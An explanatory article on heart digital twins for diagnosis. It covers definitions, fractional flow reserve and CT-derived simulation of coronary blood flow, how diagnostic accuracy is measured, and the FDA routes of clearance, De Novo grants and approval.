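# FDA Clearance of Heart Digital Twins for Diagnosis: What It Does and Does Not Establish

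## Heart digital twins, diagnostic accuracy and the meaning of "FDA approved"

A heart digital twin is a computer model of one patient's heart or arteries. Software fits the model to the patient's scans and measurements, then uses it to estimate or predict something about that patient. The best-known diagnostic kind uses a computed tomography (CT) scan of the coronary arteries, the vessels that supply the heart muscle, to calculate how much a narrowing in one of them limits blood flow. A doctor has to thread a wire into the artery to measure that directly. Companies that want to sell such software in the United States submit it to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. News reports and advertisements often call software that clears this review "FDA approved", a phrase that device law usually reserves for riskier products.

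### What counts as a digital twin

The term "digital twin" emerged around 2010 at NASA, according to the National Academies' *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024). Engineers there wanted a simulation that would use incoming sensor readings to track a vehicle throughout its life. Under the general definition written by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, a digital twin mimics a real system, takes in new data from it, can make predictions and informs decisions. Information has to flow both ways, though a person may carry it, as when a doctor reads the model's output and changes the treatment. The committee insisted that a twin is "more than just simulation and modeling", but accepted that other fields might reasonably define the term differently. The FDA's online glossary has a similar definition, but the FDA offers the glossary as education, not policy, so the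 definition does not bind manufacturers.

Medical researchers use the term much more loosely. Drummond and Gonsard (2024), in *Definitions and Characteristics of Patient Digital Twins Being Developed for Clinical Use*, noted a lack of consensus on what counts as a patient's digital twin. Tudor, Shargo and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review of human digital twins in healthcare applications*, checked 149 studies of supposed human digital twins against the National Academies' criteria, and 18 met them. The heart was the most common subject, with 43 studies, only one of which met the criteria. Engineers would call much of the rest digital models, which exchange no data automatically with the thing they represent, or digital shadows, which receive a live feed but send nothing back.

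The simplest heart digital twins model only anatomy. The French company inHEART sells software that turns CT or magnetic resonance images into a three-dimensional model of the heart, which doctors can inspect, annotate and use to plan a procedure. The model is static and does not simulate blood flow or electrical activity. A headline on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, *FDA clears inHeart's digital twin of the heart*, calls the product a digital twin, but the phrase does not appear in the clearance letter from the FDA (2024) or in the company's summary of its application.

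Blood-flow models also use physics: HeartFlow, for example, takes the shape of the coronary arteries from a CT scan and calculates the flow and pressure inside them. *Digital twins and simulations in transcatheter coronary and structural heart interventions* (Skalidis, Stalikas and colleagues, 2025) calls the result a digital twin of the coronary tree. HeartFlow's founder, Charles Taylor, also equates patient-specific blood-flow models with digital twins in *Cardiac Digital Twins*. But his definition requires a model that the patient's data both create and update, so a service that analyzes one scan once is a slightly awkward fit. *Cardiovascular Digital Twins from Physics Based to Data Driven Approaches* (Lwele and Chikweto, 2026) classes many physics-based heart models as "static snapshots" because they lack such updates.

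An electrical model simulates the wave of excitation that makes the heart muscle contract. It is built from equations for the currents that ions carry across the membrane of a heart cell, as Lwele and Chikweto explain. Natalia Trayanova, a biomedical engineer at Johns Hopkins University, builds electrical models of the hearts of patients with ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heartbeat, to find where the wave gets trapped around damaged tissue.

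A continuously updated model comes closest to what NASA had in mind, but it is rare in cardiology. Only one of the 18 studies that met Tudor and colleagues' criteria modeled the heart. Its model acted on the patient through an automated defibrillator, which shocks the heart out of a dangerous rhythm. Eight of the studies modeled metabolism. Tudor and colleagues attribute this partly to glucose monitors, which people can wear all day, and to the ease of sending patients advice about food and exercise.

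In the Associated Press report *To fix a patient's irregular heartbeat, doctors first tested its digital 'twin'* (April 2026), Trayanova applies a different test, that a true digital twin predicts how the real organ can react to different treatments ("We treat the twin before we treat the patient"). A static anatomical model fails this test however detailed it is. A standard blood-flow calculation mostly fails it too, because it estimates how severe a narrowing is now, although it does have to assume how the patient would respond to a drug that opens the small vessels. HeartFlow's Planner comes closer, because it lets a doctor alter the artery on screen and see the predicted effect on flow. An electrical model that a laboratory builds from a single scan may predict the effect of treatment very well, and so pass Trayanova's test, but still lack the updating that the National Academies require.

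The label may matter less for judging evidence than the claims people base on it. Vallée (2026), in *From digital twins to clinically trustworthy twins*, argues that the same three-dimensional heart model can be acceptable for explaining anatomy and unsafe for selecting a therapy. A tool that represents the heart's present state needs to do so accurately, while comparing possible treatments requires a claim about cause and effect, which is much harder to check. Most of the diagnostic tools are easier to check because they estimate a quantity that a doctor could also have measured.

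### Coronary narrowing and fractional flow reserve

In coronary artery disease, plaque builds up in the artery wall. The plaque can narrow the artery until too little blood gets through during exertion, causing chest pain. It can also rupture and trigger a clot that causes a heart attack.

Doctors have long relied on invasive coronary angiography to look for narrowings, passing a catheter into the arteries, injecting a contrast dye and taking X-rays. The X-rays show the channel inside the artery but not the blood flow, and a narrowing's appearance is a poor guide to how much it limits flow. *The Contemporary Role of Intracoronary Physiological Assessment* (Triantafyllis, Kotoulas and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 35% of narrowings that take up 50 to 70% of the artery's diameter are severe enough to limit flow by the usual criterion. About a fifth of those that take up 71 to 90%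 do not meet that criterion.

That criterion is fractional flow reserve (FFR). *Interpretation of Discordance Between Non-Hyperemic Pressure Ratios and Fractional Flow Reserve* sets out the procedure. The doctor advances a wire 0.014 inches thick, with a pressure sensor, past the narrowing and gives adenosine, a drug that opens the small vessels downstream so that flow rises to its maximum. The wire records the pressure beyond the narrowing (Pd) while the catheter records the pressure in the aorta, before it (Pa). Then

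FFR = Pd / Pa

If the aortic pressure is 100 and the pressure beyond the narrowing is 75, the FFR is 0.75, and the artery can deliver roughly 75% of the flow it would deliver if clear. Resistance in the small vessels normally changes with the heart's needs, but at the maximal flow the drug produces, it is low and steady, so flow is proportional to pressure. The full formula also subtracts the pressure in the veins from both readings, but doctors leave that out because it is usually close to zero.

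An FFR of 0.80 or lower usually counts as flow-limiting, a convention supported by trials. The DEFER trial, which reported in 2001, found that doctors could safely put off treating narrowings with an FFR above 0.75. The later FAME trials used 0.80, and *When Functional Assessment Meets Intravascular Imaging in Patients with Coronary Artery Disease* treats the range from 0.75 to 0.80 as a grey zone that calls for judgment. The first FAME trial randomly assigned 1,005 patients with disease in several arteries to stenting guided by angiographic appearance or by FFR. Patients in the FFR group received an average of 1.9 stents, compared with 2.7 in the angiography group. After a year, 13.2% of the FFR group had died, suffered a heart attack or needed another procedure, compared with 18.3% of the angiography group.

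Risk rises gradually as FFR falls, with no jump at 0.80. Triantafyllis and colleagues cite a registry of 5,846 patients in which, among narrowings that doctors left untreated, the rate of major cardiac events rose by about 6% for every 0.01 drop in FFR. The pressure-wire measurement can also be wrong. A catheter that sits too deep in the artery lowers the aortic reading, which raises the ratio and can hide a real obstruction. Disease in the small vessels can do the same by keeping flow below its proper maximum. When researchers corrected more than 1,600 measurements for pressure on the venous side, 9% moved from above 0.80 to 0.80 or below, although no value changed by more than 0.03. Triantafyllis and colleagues call FFR the gold standard but caution that a comparison with it shows agreement between methods, not validation against "absolute truth".

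FFR-CT, an estimate of FFR that software calculates from a CT scan, is attractive because it might spare many patients the catheter. Taylor estimates that about 40% of patients who enter the catheterization laboratory have an obstructed artery and that about 40% of those have a positive FFR, so about 16 in 100 have both. Taylor owns shares in HeartFlow, and the percentages come from studies from 2009 and 2010, so 16 in 100 is better read as a rough estimate than as a current rate.

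### How researchers score a diagnostic test

To measure FFR-CT's accuracy, researchers give the same patients both tests and treat the pressure wire as the reference standard, the test whose result is taken as correct. A value of 0.80 or lower counts as positive on either test. The following example uses invented numbers for 100 patients with one suspicious narrowing each.

| | Wire FFR 0.80 or lower | Wire FFR above 0.80 | Total |
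|---|---|---|---|
| FFR-CT 0.80 or lower | 36 | 12 | 48 |
| FFR-CT above 0.80 | 4 | 48 | 52 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with a flow-limiting narrowing whom the test correctly identifies, here 36 of 40, or 90%. Specificity is the share of patients without one whom the test correctly clears, here 48 of 60, or 80%. Both use the table's column totals as denominators, and the columns group patients by whether they actually have a flow-limiting narrowing.

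A doctor who has a patient's result needs to read along the rows. Positive predictive value is the chance that a positive result is right, here 36 of 48, or 75%. Negative predictive value is the chance that a negative result is right, here 48 of 52, or about 92%. The two tests agree in 84 of 100 patients, an overall accuracy of 84%.

Predictive values depend heavily on how common the disease is among the patients tested. Suppose that only 10 of the 100 patients had a flow-limiting narrowing, while sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. The test would correctly flag 9 of the 10 and wrongly flag 18 of the other 90. Positive predictive value would fall to 9 in 27, or a third, and negative predictive value would rise to almost 99%. This matters when developers quote only predictive values. Duke University's *Non-Invasive Diagnostics for Coronary Artery Disease* reports that 90.2% of positive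 results and 89.6% of negative ones were right for a flow simulation that the university's researchers also call a digital twin. The positive predictive value would probably be lower at a clinic whose patients have less disease than those in the Duke group's two-center study.

The same software will look worse in a study with many narrowings close to the 0.80 cut-off. A wire value of 0.81 and a software value of 0.79 count as a disagreement, though they differ by only 0.02, while a wire value of 0.40 and a software value of 0.79 count as agreement. *CT-FFR by expanding coronary tree with Newton–Krylov–Schwarz method* gives results for 133 arteries with a wire FFR between 0.75 and 0.85, which are among the hardest to classify. The calculation had a sensitivity of 81.4% and a specificity of 78.4% in this group. Calling every narrowing of at least 50% on the CT scan positive gave a sensitivity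 of 83.1% and a specificity of 48.7%. In these arteries, the simulation produced fewer false alarms than the plain scan but caught no more disease. These percentages count arteries, not people, and one patient can contribute several arteries.

### Cleared, granted, approved

The FDA sorts devices by risk, and the term for its decision depends on the risk level. It *approves* the highest-risk devices, such as mechanical heart valves, through premarket approval (PMA), which requires the maker to show with valid scientific evidence a reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective for its intended use. It *clears* a moderate-risk device when the maker shows, in a 510(k) application, that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. It *grants* a De Novo request for a low- or moderate-risk device of a new type. In July 2026, Caristo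 Diagnostics announced a De Novo grant for CaRi-Heart, which quantifies inflammation in the coronary arteries (Hodson, 2026, *FDA Grants De Novo Authorization for Coronary Inflammation Quantification Technology*). "Authorized" covers all three decisions.

An *investigational* device has none of them. An investigational device exemption (IDE) lets doctors use the device in a clinical study but does not give the maker the right to sell it. The Johns Hopkins electrical twin was at this stage in the trial that AP described, where the FDA allowed it to guide the treatment of just 10 patients. According to the FDA, an entry in its registration database ("FDA registered") does not denote approval, clearance or authorization.

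"FDA approved" is usually the wrong phrase for heart-modeling software used in diagnosis, because such software has generally reached the US market as a moderate-risk device, through clearance or a De Novo grant. The mistake is common. Medical Device Network repeated HeartFlow's description of its plaque-measuring tool as "FDA-approved", while Fierce Biotech's *Heartflow's updated coronary plaque analysis AI nets FDA clearance, more payer coverage* correctly uses "clearance". Even inHEART called its earlier, cleared product "FDA-approved" in the summary it filed with the agency. In its letter to the company, the FDA found the new version "substantially equivalent" and cited 21 CFR 807.97, under which a company misbrands its device if it presents clearance as official approval.

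Clearance rests on a comparison with an earlier product, and the evidence behind it may be modest or extensive, depending on what that comparison requires. A reader who sees "approved" may instead think that the maker had to prove the software safe and effective on its own.

### Four claims that need separate evidence

An FDA decision settles the narrowest claim about a heart twin, which is that its maker may lawfully sell it in the United States for a stated intended use.

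A different claim is that the software's output agrees with a reference test. Studies that fill in a table like the one above can support this claim, at least for patients like those in the study. The reference varies by product. For its 2024 clearance, inHEART had experts correct the software's outlines of the heart on 100 CT scans, then compared the results with outlines that outside radiologists had accepted. The overlap averaged 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match. This is good evidence that the software, with experts' corrections, can capture the shape of a heart chamber, but it provides no evidence about blood flow.

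Even an accurate number from the software may not improve a doctor's diagnosis. The doctor may ignore it, misread it, or already have reached the right answer from the scan. The hospital group MemorialCare lists "improved diagnostic accuracy" among the benefits of HeartFlow's analysis for patients. Supporting that claim requires comparing the diagnoses doctors make with the software to those they make without it.

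Patients care most about whether they fare better, with fewer heart attacks, less chest pain and fewer unnecessary procedures. FAME provided evidence of this kind for the pressure wire. That evidence does not automatically apply to FFR-CT, even if it agrees with the wire most of the time, because patients may get different treatment when the two tests disagree. In the invented table, the tests disagree on 16 of every 100 patients. Four of them might go home with an undetected obstruction, and 12 might undergo a catheter procedure for a narrowing that does not limit flow.

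## How a CT scan becomes a simulated blood-flow measurement

Unlike the pressure-wire procedure, a CT scan does not measure the two pressures in the FFR ratio. It shows the shape of the arteries while the patient lies at rest, and the software has to calculate how much blood would flow through them if a drug had opened the small vessels downstream. HeartFlow was the first company to sell this analysis in the United States, and its analysis usually takes one to four hours per patient, according to Skalidis and colleagues. The fullest public account of its method is *Noninvasive Fractional Flow Reserve Derived From Coronary Computed Tomography Angiography* (Otake, Taylor and colleagues, 2017). That account is well informed but not neutral, because Taylor founded the company.

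### From scan to three-dimensional model

How the patient is prepared for the scan affects the result. Doctors measure FFR with the wire after giving nitroglycerin, which widens the coronary arteries, so the arteries need to be equally wide during the scan. Otake and colleagues report that nitrates widen large coronary arteries by 15% or more and smaller ones by 30 to 40%. Without nitrates, the arteries would be narrower in the scan than during the wire measurement, and the software would tend to calculate too low an FFR. In DeFACTO, an early trial of HeartFlow's software, specificity was 75% in arteries of patients who took nitrates within half an hour before the scan and 54% in arteries of the other patients. Most patients also take a beta-blocker to slow the heart, ideally to below 60 beats a minute, because motion blurs the image.

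HeartFlow then checks the scan's quality, scoring each artery by the number and length of stretches where its edge is unreadable. The usual causes are heavy calcium deposits, motion, weak contrast dye and misaligned image slices. A patient whose scan fails the check gets no FFR-CT value. In DeFACTO, 11% of scans failed, and in the later NXT trial, 13% did.

The next step is segmentation, which marks the parts of the image that lie inside the artery's channel. Machine-learning algorithms make the first tracing. HeartFlow trained them on millions of images with the anatomy already marked, according to its annual report for 2025 (*Form 10-K*). Human analysts inspect the tracing and correct it where necessary, and the algorithms build the final model from the corrected version.

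The company stores these corrections as training examples for later versions, but the software does not change from one patient to the next. HeartFlow has used deep learning, which is machine learning with many-layered neural networks, since 2015, according to its summary of the application for a July 2025 clearance (FDA, 2025). It freezes every algorithm before validation and release. The analysts' share of the work is likely to shrink. In March 2026, the investor site MarketBeat reported that HeartFlow planned to start automating most of the processing later that year, while keeping one final human check.

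The finished model covers the first part of the aorta and the coronary arteries down to a diameter of about 1 mm. It must include the side branches as well as the narrowed artery, because the amount of heart muscle beyond a narrowing affects how much blood flows through the narrowing. The same narrowing causes a larger pressure drop in an artery that supplies a lot of muscle than in one that supplies little.

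### Boundary conditions

The arteries in the model end where real arteries continue into vessels too small for CT to show. The software needs a pressure, flow or resistance at each of these ends before it can calculate anything in between. These values, called boundary conditions, directly determine how faithful a simulation is, according to the review *The Anatomy of Coronary Risk* (2025), and researchers use generic ones when they have no measurements from inside the patient. FFR-CT normally lacks these measurements because its purpose is to avoid the catheter needed to take them.

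HeartFlow first estimates the total coronary flow at rest. More heart muscle needs more blood, so the software measures the muscle of the left ventricle, the main pumping chamber, on the scan and applies a scaling law:

Q_rest ∝ M^(3/4)

Here Q_rest is resting flow and M is muscle mass. Under this law, a heart with 20% more muscle has about 15% more resting flow. Part of the evidence for the law comes from a study in pigs, which found an exponent of 0.74. Otake and colleagues also cite human scans in which average resting flow ranged from 0.82 to 0.97 mL per minute per gram of muscle across patient groups. If flow per gram were constant, the larger heart would have 20% more flow instead of 15%, but that difference is small compared with the variation among people. Some academic models don't use muscle mass at all. *Multi-fidelity estimators for coronary circulation models under clinically-informed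 data uncertainty* (2019), for example, assigns the coronary arteries 4% of all the blood the heart pumps.

The patient's blood pressure and the estimated flow together give the total resistance at rest. *An automated and time efficient framework for simulation of coronary blood flow* (2024), which describes an academic model built along similar lines, writes this as

R_rest = P_ao / Q_rest

where P_ao is the pressure in the aorta. Nearly all of this resistance normally lies in the small vessels that the scan cannot show.

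The software then has to divide the resistance among the branches. Arteries adapt their width over time to the flow they carry, so a branch's normal width indicates its share of the flow. Under a common rule, flow is proportional to the radius raised to the power 2.6. *Multi-fidelity estimators* uses this exponent and cites earlier work in which varying it from 2.4 to 2.8 made a negligible difference.

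An example with invented numbers shows why the exponent matters so little. Suppose the aortic pressure is 90 mmHg and 150 mL of blood per minute flows into two branches with normal radii of 1.5 and 1.2 mm. Total resistance is 90/150, or 0.60 mmHg per mL/min. Under the rule, 64% of the flow, or 96 mL/min, goes into the wider branch, so the resistance beyond that branch is 90/96, or about 0.94. The narrower branch gets the other 54 mL/min, so the resistance beyond it is about 1.67. Changing the exponent to 2.4 or 2.8 would change the wider branch's share only to 63% or 65%.

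The model so far describes a patient at rest, but FFR depends on maximal flow (hyperemia). In place of adenosine, the software lowers the resistance at the ends of the model. HeartFlow took the size of this reduction from an older experiment, in which researchers gave various doses of adenosine to 31 patients with normal or only mildly narrowed coronary arteries and recorded how far resistance fell. The academic model in *An automated and time efficient framework* calculates the fall from the patient's resting heart rate, and the paper notes that flow generally rises about fourfold. If resistance in the example falls to a quarter of its resting value, the resistance beyond the wider branch becomes about 0.23, and 384 mL/min would flow through that branch if it were clear.

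The software sets resistances and calculates the flow from them, an important difference from a simpler method that fixes each branch's share of the flow according to its width. *Reliability of characterising coronary artery flow with the flow-split outflow strategy* (2025) compared the simpler method with simulations that coupled the arteries to a model of the vessels downstream. The differences were negligible at rest, but at maximal flow the two methods gave significantly different FFR values, and the simpler method tended to send too much blood through severely narrowed branches.

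The most questionable assumption is that every patient's small vessels respond to adenosine as those of the 31 patients did. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2018) argue in *A new CFD based non-invasive method for functional diagnosis of coronary stenosis* that approximate modeling of maximal flow limits FFR-CT's accuracy. They propose simulating a range of conditions and plotting pressure against flow for each narrowing. The assumption is most worrying for patients with diseased small vessels, which cannot open fully. For these patients, the model would overestimate flow through the narrowing, calculate too large a pressure drop and possibly give a false positive.

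Otake and colleagues accept that this could happen but doubt that it is common. They argue that small-vessel disease reduces flow, so the artery upstream should shrink over time, and the model would reflect the smaller width. They add that arteries that look clear are not always healthy. In one study of patients with a severe narrowing elsewhere, about 18% of the arteries with no visible local narrowing had a wire FFR of 0.80 or lower. The argument about shrinking arteries is plausible, but it is not based on measurements in these patients.

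### Solving the flow equations

With the shape and the boundary conditions in place, the rest is physics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid of constant density and viscosity, they are

∇ · **u** = 0

ρ(∂**u**/∂t + **u** · ∇**u**) = −∇p + μ∇²**u**

where **u** is the blood's velocity, p its pressure, ρ its density, μ its viscosity (its resistance to flowing) and t time. The symbol ∇ stands for the rate at which a quantity changes from place to place. The first equation means that as much blood leaves any small region as enters it. The second is Newton's law that force equals mass times acceleration. Its left side is the mass of a small volume of blood times its acceleration, and its right side adds the push from differences in pressure to the drag from friction.

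Blood's viscosity is not exactly constant, and artery walls flex. Researchers have debated how much ignoring either fact matters, as Torii and Yacoub (2021) note in *CT-based fractional flow reserve*.

No formula solves these equations for an irregular artery, so the software divides the channel into a fine mesh and finds an approximate solution on it, a technique called computational fluid dynamics. Morris, Silva Soto and colleagues (2017), in *Fast Virtual Fractional Flow Reserve Based Upon Steady-State Computational Fluid Dynamics Analysis*, used one to two million mesh elements for each artery. The solution gives a velocity and a pressure throughout the model, and the software then calculates

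FFR-CT = mean pressure at a point in the coronary artery / mean pressure in the aorta

at simulated maximal flow. Suppose that the wider branch in the example has a narrowing with a resistance of 0.045. Flow falls from 384 to about 322 mL/min, the pressure beyond the narrowing is about 75.5 mmHg, and FFR-CT is 75.5/90, or 0.84. The wire gives a value only where its sensor sits, while the simulation gives one all along the tree.

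The FDA's summary of its original decision, reproduced in Innolitics' *HEARTFLOW FFRCT* (2014), describes the report the doctor receives. The report shows the arteries in color, from red at 0.70 or below, through yellow near 0.80, to blue near 1. A table beside the picture gives the average error for each color in the NXT trial. Between 0.76 and 0.80, the software read 0.03 lower than the wire on average, with a standard deviation of 0.08, so a value in that range could easily belong on the other side of the cut-off.

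Vessels under 1.8 mm appear in grey and are marked "unavailable" because HeartFlow had not fully established how well the method works in them. Where part of the scan was unclear, the report lists the assumptions that the analysts or the patient's doctor made about the anatomy.

### Machine learning, physics and assumptions

The FDA's 2025 clearance describes HeartFlow's product as "AI-based". The product uses machine learning mostly to determine the shape of the arteries, and it gets the pressure values from a physics calculation.

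| Quantity | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Shape of the arteries | The patient's CT scan, through machine learning and analysts' corrections |
| Heart muscle mass | The patient's CT scan |
| Aortic pressure | A blood pressure reading from the patient's arm |
| Total resting flow | A scaling law based on muscle mass |
| Each branch's share of resistance | A rule based on the artery's normal width |
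| Fall in resistance at maximal flow | The average response in a small group of other patients |
| Blood density and viscosity | Assumed values |
| Pressure and velocity in the arteries | The Navier–Stokes equations |

A doctor can spot a bad tracing by comparing the traced arteries with the original scan. The resistance of the small vessels is much harder to check, since the scan doesn't measure it. In its 2014 summary, the FDA warns that abnormal or poorly working heart muscle can distort the results. This makes sense given the scaling law, because scarred muscle adds to the heart's mass but probably needs less blood than healthy muscle. An error in the blood pressure reading matters less unless it is large, because FFR is a ratio.

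### How a small tracing error grows

For smooth, steady flow through a long, straight, round tube, resistance follows Poiseuille's law:

R = 8μL / (πr⁴)

where L is the tube's length and r its radius. If the software traces the radius 10% too small, the calculated resistance is 1/0.9⁴, or about 1.52, times the true value, an error of 52%. Tracing the radius 10% too large makes resistance about 32% too low.

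In the example, the first error raises the narrowing's resistance from 0.045 to about 0.069 and lowers FFR-CT from 0.84 to 0.77, so a narrowing that does not limit flow by the usual criterion now appears to do so. The same 10% error in a milder narrowing, with a true FFR of 0.95, would lower the result only to about 0.93. The milder narrowing's resistance is a small part of the total, so even a large error in it has little effect on the ratio.

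Poiseuille's law is only a rough guide to real narrowings, which are short and irregular. Blood speeds up through the tight part and forms eddies where the artery widens again, and the energy lost in the eddies does not return as pressure. Morris and colleagues therefore describe the pressure drop across a narrowing with two terms:

ΔP = z₁Q + z₂Q²

Here Q is the flow, and z₁ and z₂ depend on the artery's shape. Poiseuille's law covers only the first term. Because of the second term, doubling the flow more than doubles the pressure drop, so the resistance of a narrowing changes with the flow.

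Critics have used the fourth power to argue that CT images are too coarse for FFR-CT. Otake and colleagues reply that the pressure drop depends on the inverse square of the channel's area, and that CT measures area. This helps less than it may seem to, because in a round channel, a radius 10% too small means an area 19% too small, which makes the calculated pressure drop the same 52% too high.

A tighter narrowing reduces the flow through it, which offsets part of the increase in the pressure drop. CT images are in shades of grey, so a pixel that the artery only partly fills has an intermediate brightness, which lets the software place the artery's edge inside the pixel. Otake and colleagues compared CT with optical coherence tomography, which uses light to image an artery from the inside. They put the accuracy of CT's minimum diameters at about 0.26 mm, which is finer than the scan's typical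 resolution but still 17% of the width of a 1.5 mm channel.

Researchers disagree about whether the tracing or the assumed resistance causes more error. Otake and colleagues cite an analysis of HeartFlow's method in which the minimum diameter had the largest effect, followed by the resistance at the ends of the model, viscosity and the length of the narrowing. The combined uncertainty was only slightly larger than the largest individual uncertainty. Morris and colleagues instead found that small-vessel resistance accounted for 59% of the variation in computed FFR and the artery's shape for 33%.

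Other results fall in between. *Fractional Flow Reserve Evaluated as Metric of Coronary Stenosis* cites a study in which the fall in resistance from rest to maximal flow mattered most overall, while shape had more influence when FFR was low. *Analysis identifying minimal governing parameters for clinically accurate in silico fractional flow* reports that the heart's total output and the degree of narrowing were the leading influences in 50 patients.

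These rankings conflict partly because each depends on how widely the researchers let every input vary. Morris and colleagues based their ranges on the differences among their patients. That is a reasonable way to measure how much accuracy a model loses by using an average resistance for everyone, but it does not show how much error a blurred CT scan introduces. A better scanner would improve the tracing but do little to improve the resistance estimate.

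### Faster solvers, X-ray images and plaque

Solving the full equations is slow, and several products and research models avoid it. Morris and colleagues cut the computing time from more than 36 hours to less than 4 minutes by running two steady-flow simulations, using them to find z₁ and z₂, and calculating the rest from the two-term equation. For every artery, the result fell on the same side of the 0.80 cut-off as the wire reading, but the researchers had derived the small-vessel resistance from the wire readings. The study therefore shows that the shortcut is fast and loses little accuracy in the calculation, but it provides almost no evidence of how well the shortcut would work without a wire. HeartFlow's Planner also uses a simplified solver, according to the clearance record that Innolitics (2019) reproduces.

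Machine learning can replace the solver. *Computed Tomography-Derived Fractional Flow Reserve* explains that a network trained on many model arteries can predict FFR directly from an artery's anatomy. It can give a result almost immediately on a hospital's own computer, whereas the early physics-based method involved sending scans to a supercomputer elsewhere. If the training values came from a flow solver, the network's predictions also depend on that solver's assumptions about small vessels.

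Lwele and Chikweto say machine learning needs little computing power to run but is hard to interpret, and they warn that data-driven models may be less robust. The risk is clearest for arteries unlike those in the training set, because the network's output does not have to obey the laws of flow. Lwele and Chikweto also rate the clinical readiness of three-dimensional flow simulation as low, which is hard to reconcile with HeartFlow's count of more than 600,000 patients.

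Other products reconstruct the artery from the X-ray images of an invasive angiogram. They usually apply a simplified flow or resistance model and give a result in under five minutes, according to Skalidis and colleagues. The FDA cleared one of them, SpectraWave's X1-FFR, in October 2025 (FDA, 2025). The patient still needs a catheter, but the doctor can skip the pressure wire and the adenosine. The catheter can also measure aortic pressure directly, as it did in the study by Morris and colleagues. However, an ordinary angiogram does not show how thick the heart muscle is, so these products need another way to estimate flow. They suit patients who are already in the catheterization laboratory, while FFR-CT can help decide whether a patient should go there.

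Elucid, a company in the same market, includes the makeup of the plaque in its calculation. The FDA cleared its FFR-IQ software in autumn 2026, as Hodson (2026) reports in *FFR-CT Software Gets FDA Clearance*. Elucid reasons that the type and amount of plaque affect how far an artery can widen, so two narrowings that look equally tight may limit flow differently. The company's earlier plaque software, PlaqueIQ, first reduces motion blur in the scan and the glare that makes calcium look larger than it is. Analysts then trace the arteries, and the software classifies the tissue in their walls, according to Cardiovascular News' *US FDA clears Elucid's PlaqueIQ imaging analysis software*.

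If plaque predicts how an artery responds, FFR-IQ could replace part of an average with information about the individual patient. But the scan still wouldn't show the small vessels downstream, which provide most of the resistance to blood flow in a healthy heart.

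## The legal routes to clinical use in the United States

Before the FDA examines how accurate a heart model is, the company has to determine whether its software is legally a medical device and, if so, how risky it is. Both answers depend heavily on the intended use, which covers what the company says the product is for, which patients it is meant for, and who will use it. Two programs that analyze the same scan can fall under different rules if their makers claim different uses for them.

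### When software counts as a device

US law defines a device partly by its purpose, so software intended for diagnosing or treating disease can be one. In 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act made an exception for some of the software that advises doctors, known as clinical decision support. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exception. Software escapes device regulation only if it meets all four of these conditions:

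1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes measurements from the body.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that the professional does not mainly rely on them.

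FFR-CT fails the first condition because it starts from a CT scan. The FDA lists software that computes or approximates fractional flow reserve from CT images among its examples of devices. In the FDA's view, such software also fails the second condition, because a scan is not "medical information" as that condition uses the term, and the third, because it gives a specific diagnostic output. The FDA assumes in this example that the software meets the fourth condition. The software would therefore still be a device even if the company published every equation and boundary condition in its model.

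Models that show only anatomy are regulated no more leniently. The list also includes software that turns CT data into three-dimensional models for planning orthopedic or dental surgery.

The rule distinguishes between an image and a written account of it. A radiologist's report on a scan counts as medical information. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that summarizes the radiologist's findings and adds a diagnostic recommendation based on guidelines, provided that a professional reviews and finalizes the result. The FDA would regulate the same software if it took its own measurements from the image.

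That leniency depends on a policy in the January 2026 guidance. The FDA still considers that software giving a single specific recommendation fails the third condition, but it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the revision is not a fundamental deregulatory shift. Bill Lotter, a researcher at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, told Carey, in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, that the revision would have little effect on traditional radiology AI, because software that analyzes images directly is still a device. The four conditions are in the statute, so the FDA could not remove the one about images by rewriting its nonbinding guidance.

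Heart models that run on data from wearable sensors are also likely to be devices. The FDA treats a single blood pressure reading as medical information but repeated readings from a sensor as a pattern, and software that analyzes a pattern fails the first condition. The FDA also classes software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from data such as daily heart rate and blood pressure as a device, because it gives a specific output and supports time-critical decisions. The FDA worries that urgency increases automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, because they have no time to consider anything else.

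### How intended use and risk decide the route

The law sorts devices into three classes. All devices must meet general controls, which include registration, good manufacturing practice and truthful labeling. These controls are enough for class I devices. Class II devices may also have to meet special controls, which are requirements written for one type of device. Class III is for devices that need premarket approval.

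A device of a new type starts in class III by default, even if it poses little danger. The FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014) explains that a 510(k) decision also classifies the device. If the FDA finds a new device equivalent to an older one, the new device goes into the same class and has to meet the same requirements. Otherwise, it goes into class III, and the company needs premarket approval or a De Novo grant to sell it.

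Caristo Diagnostics, a University of Oxford spinout, has used two routes for software that analyzes the same kind of heart scan. CaRi-Plaque measures plaque and narrowing in the coronary arteries, and the FDA cleared it in February 2025 as an image-processing system. CaRi-Heart estimates a patient's risk of dying from cardiovascular disease within ten years. Caristo filed a De Novo request for that use, presumably because the company found no suitable predicate.

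A company can also lower the risk of its product by limiting what doctors may use it for. An error in a pressure estimate should do less harm if doctors consider the estimate alongside other information than if the software chooses the treatment. In 2026, the FDA created two new categories of heart software, and its definitions of both say the software must be used with other information and not direct treatment on its own.

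### 510(k): is it equivalent to something already on the market?

The legal test for clearance is substantial equivalence, defined in section 513(i) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The new device must have the same intended use as its predicate. It must also have the same technological characteristics, or the company must show that it is as safe and effective as the predicate and does not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. The FDA can ask for clinical data if it needs them to decide.

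Clearance is based on comparison with a predicate device, but it has some connection to safety and effectiveness. The predicate is in its class because the FDA considers that class's controls sufficient to provide reasonable assurance of both. A cleared device is subject to the same controls, so its clearance relies on a judgment the FDA made about an earlier product. How well that judgment applies after several generations of products depends on how far each one departs from the last.

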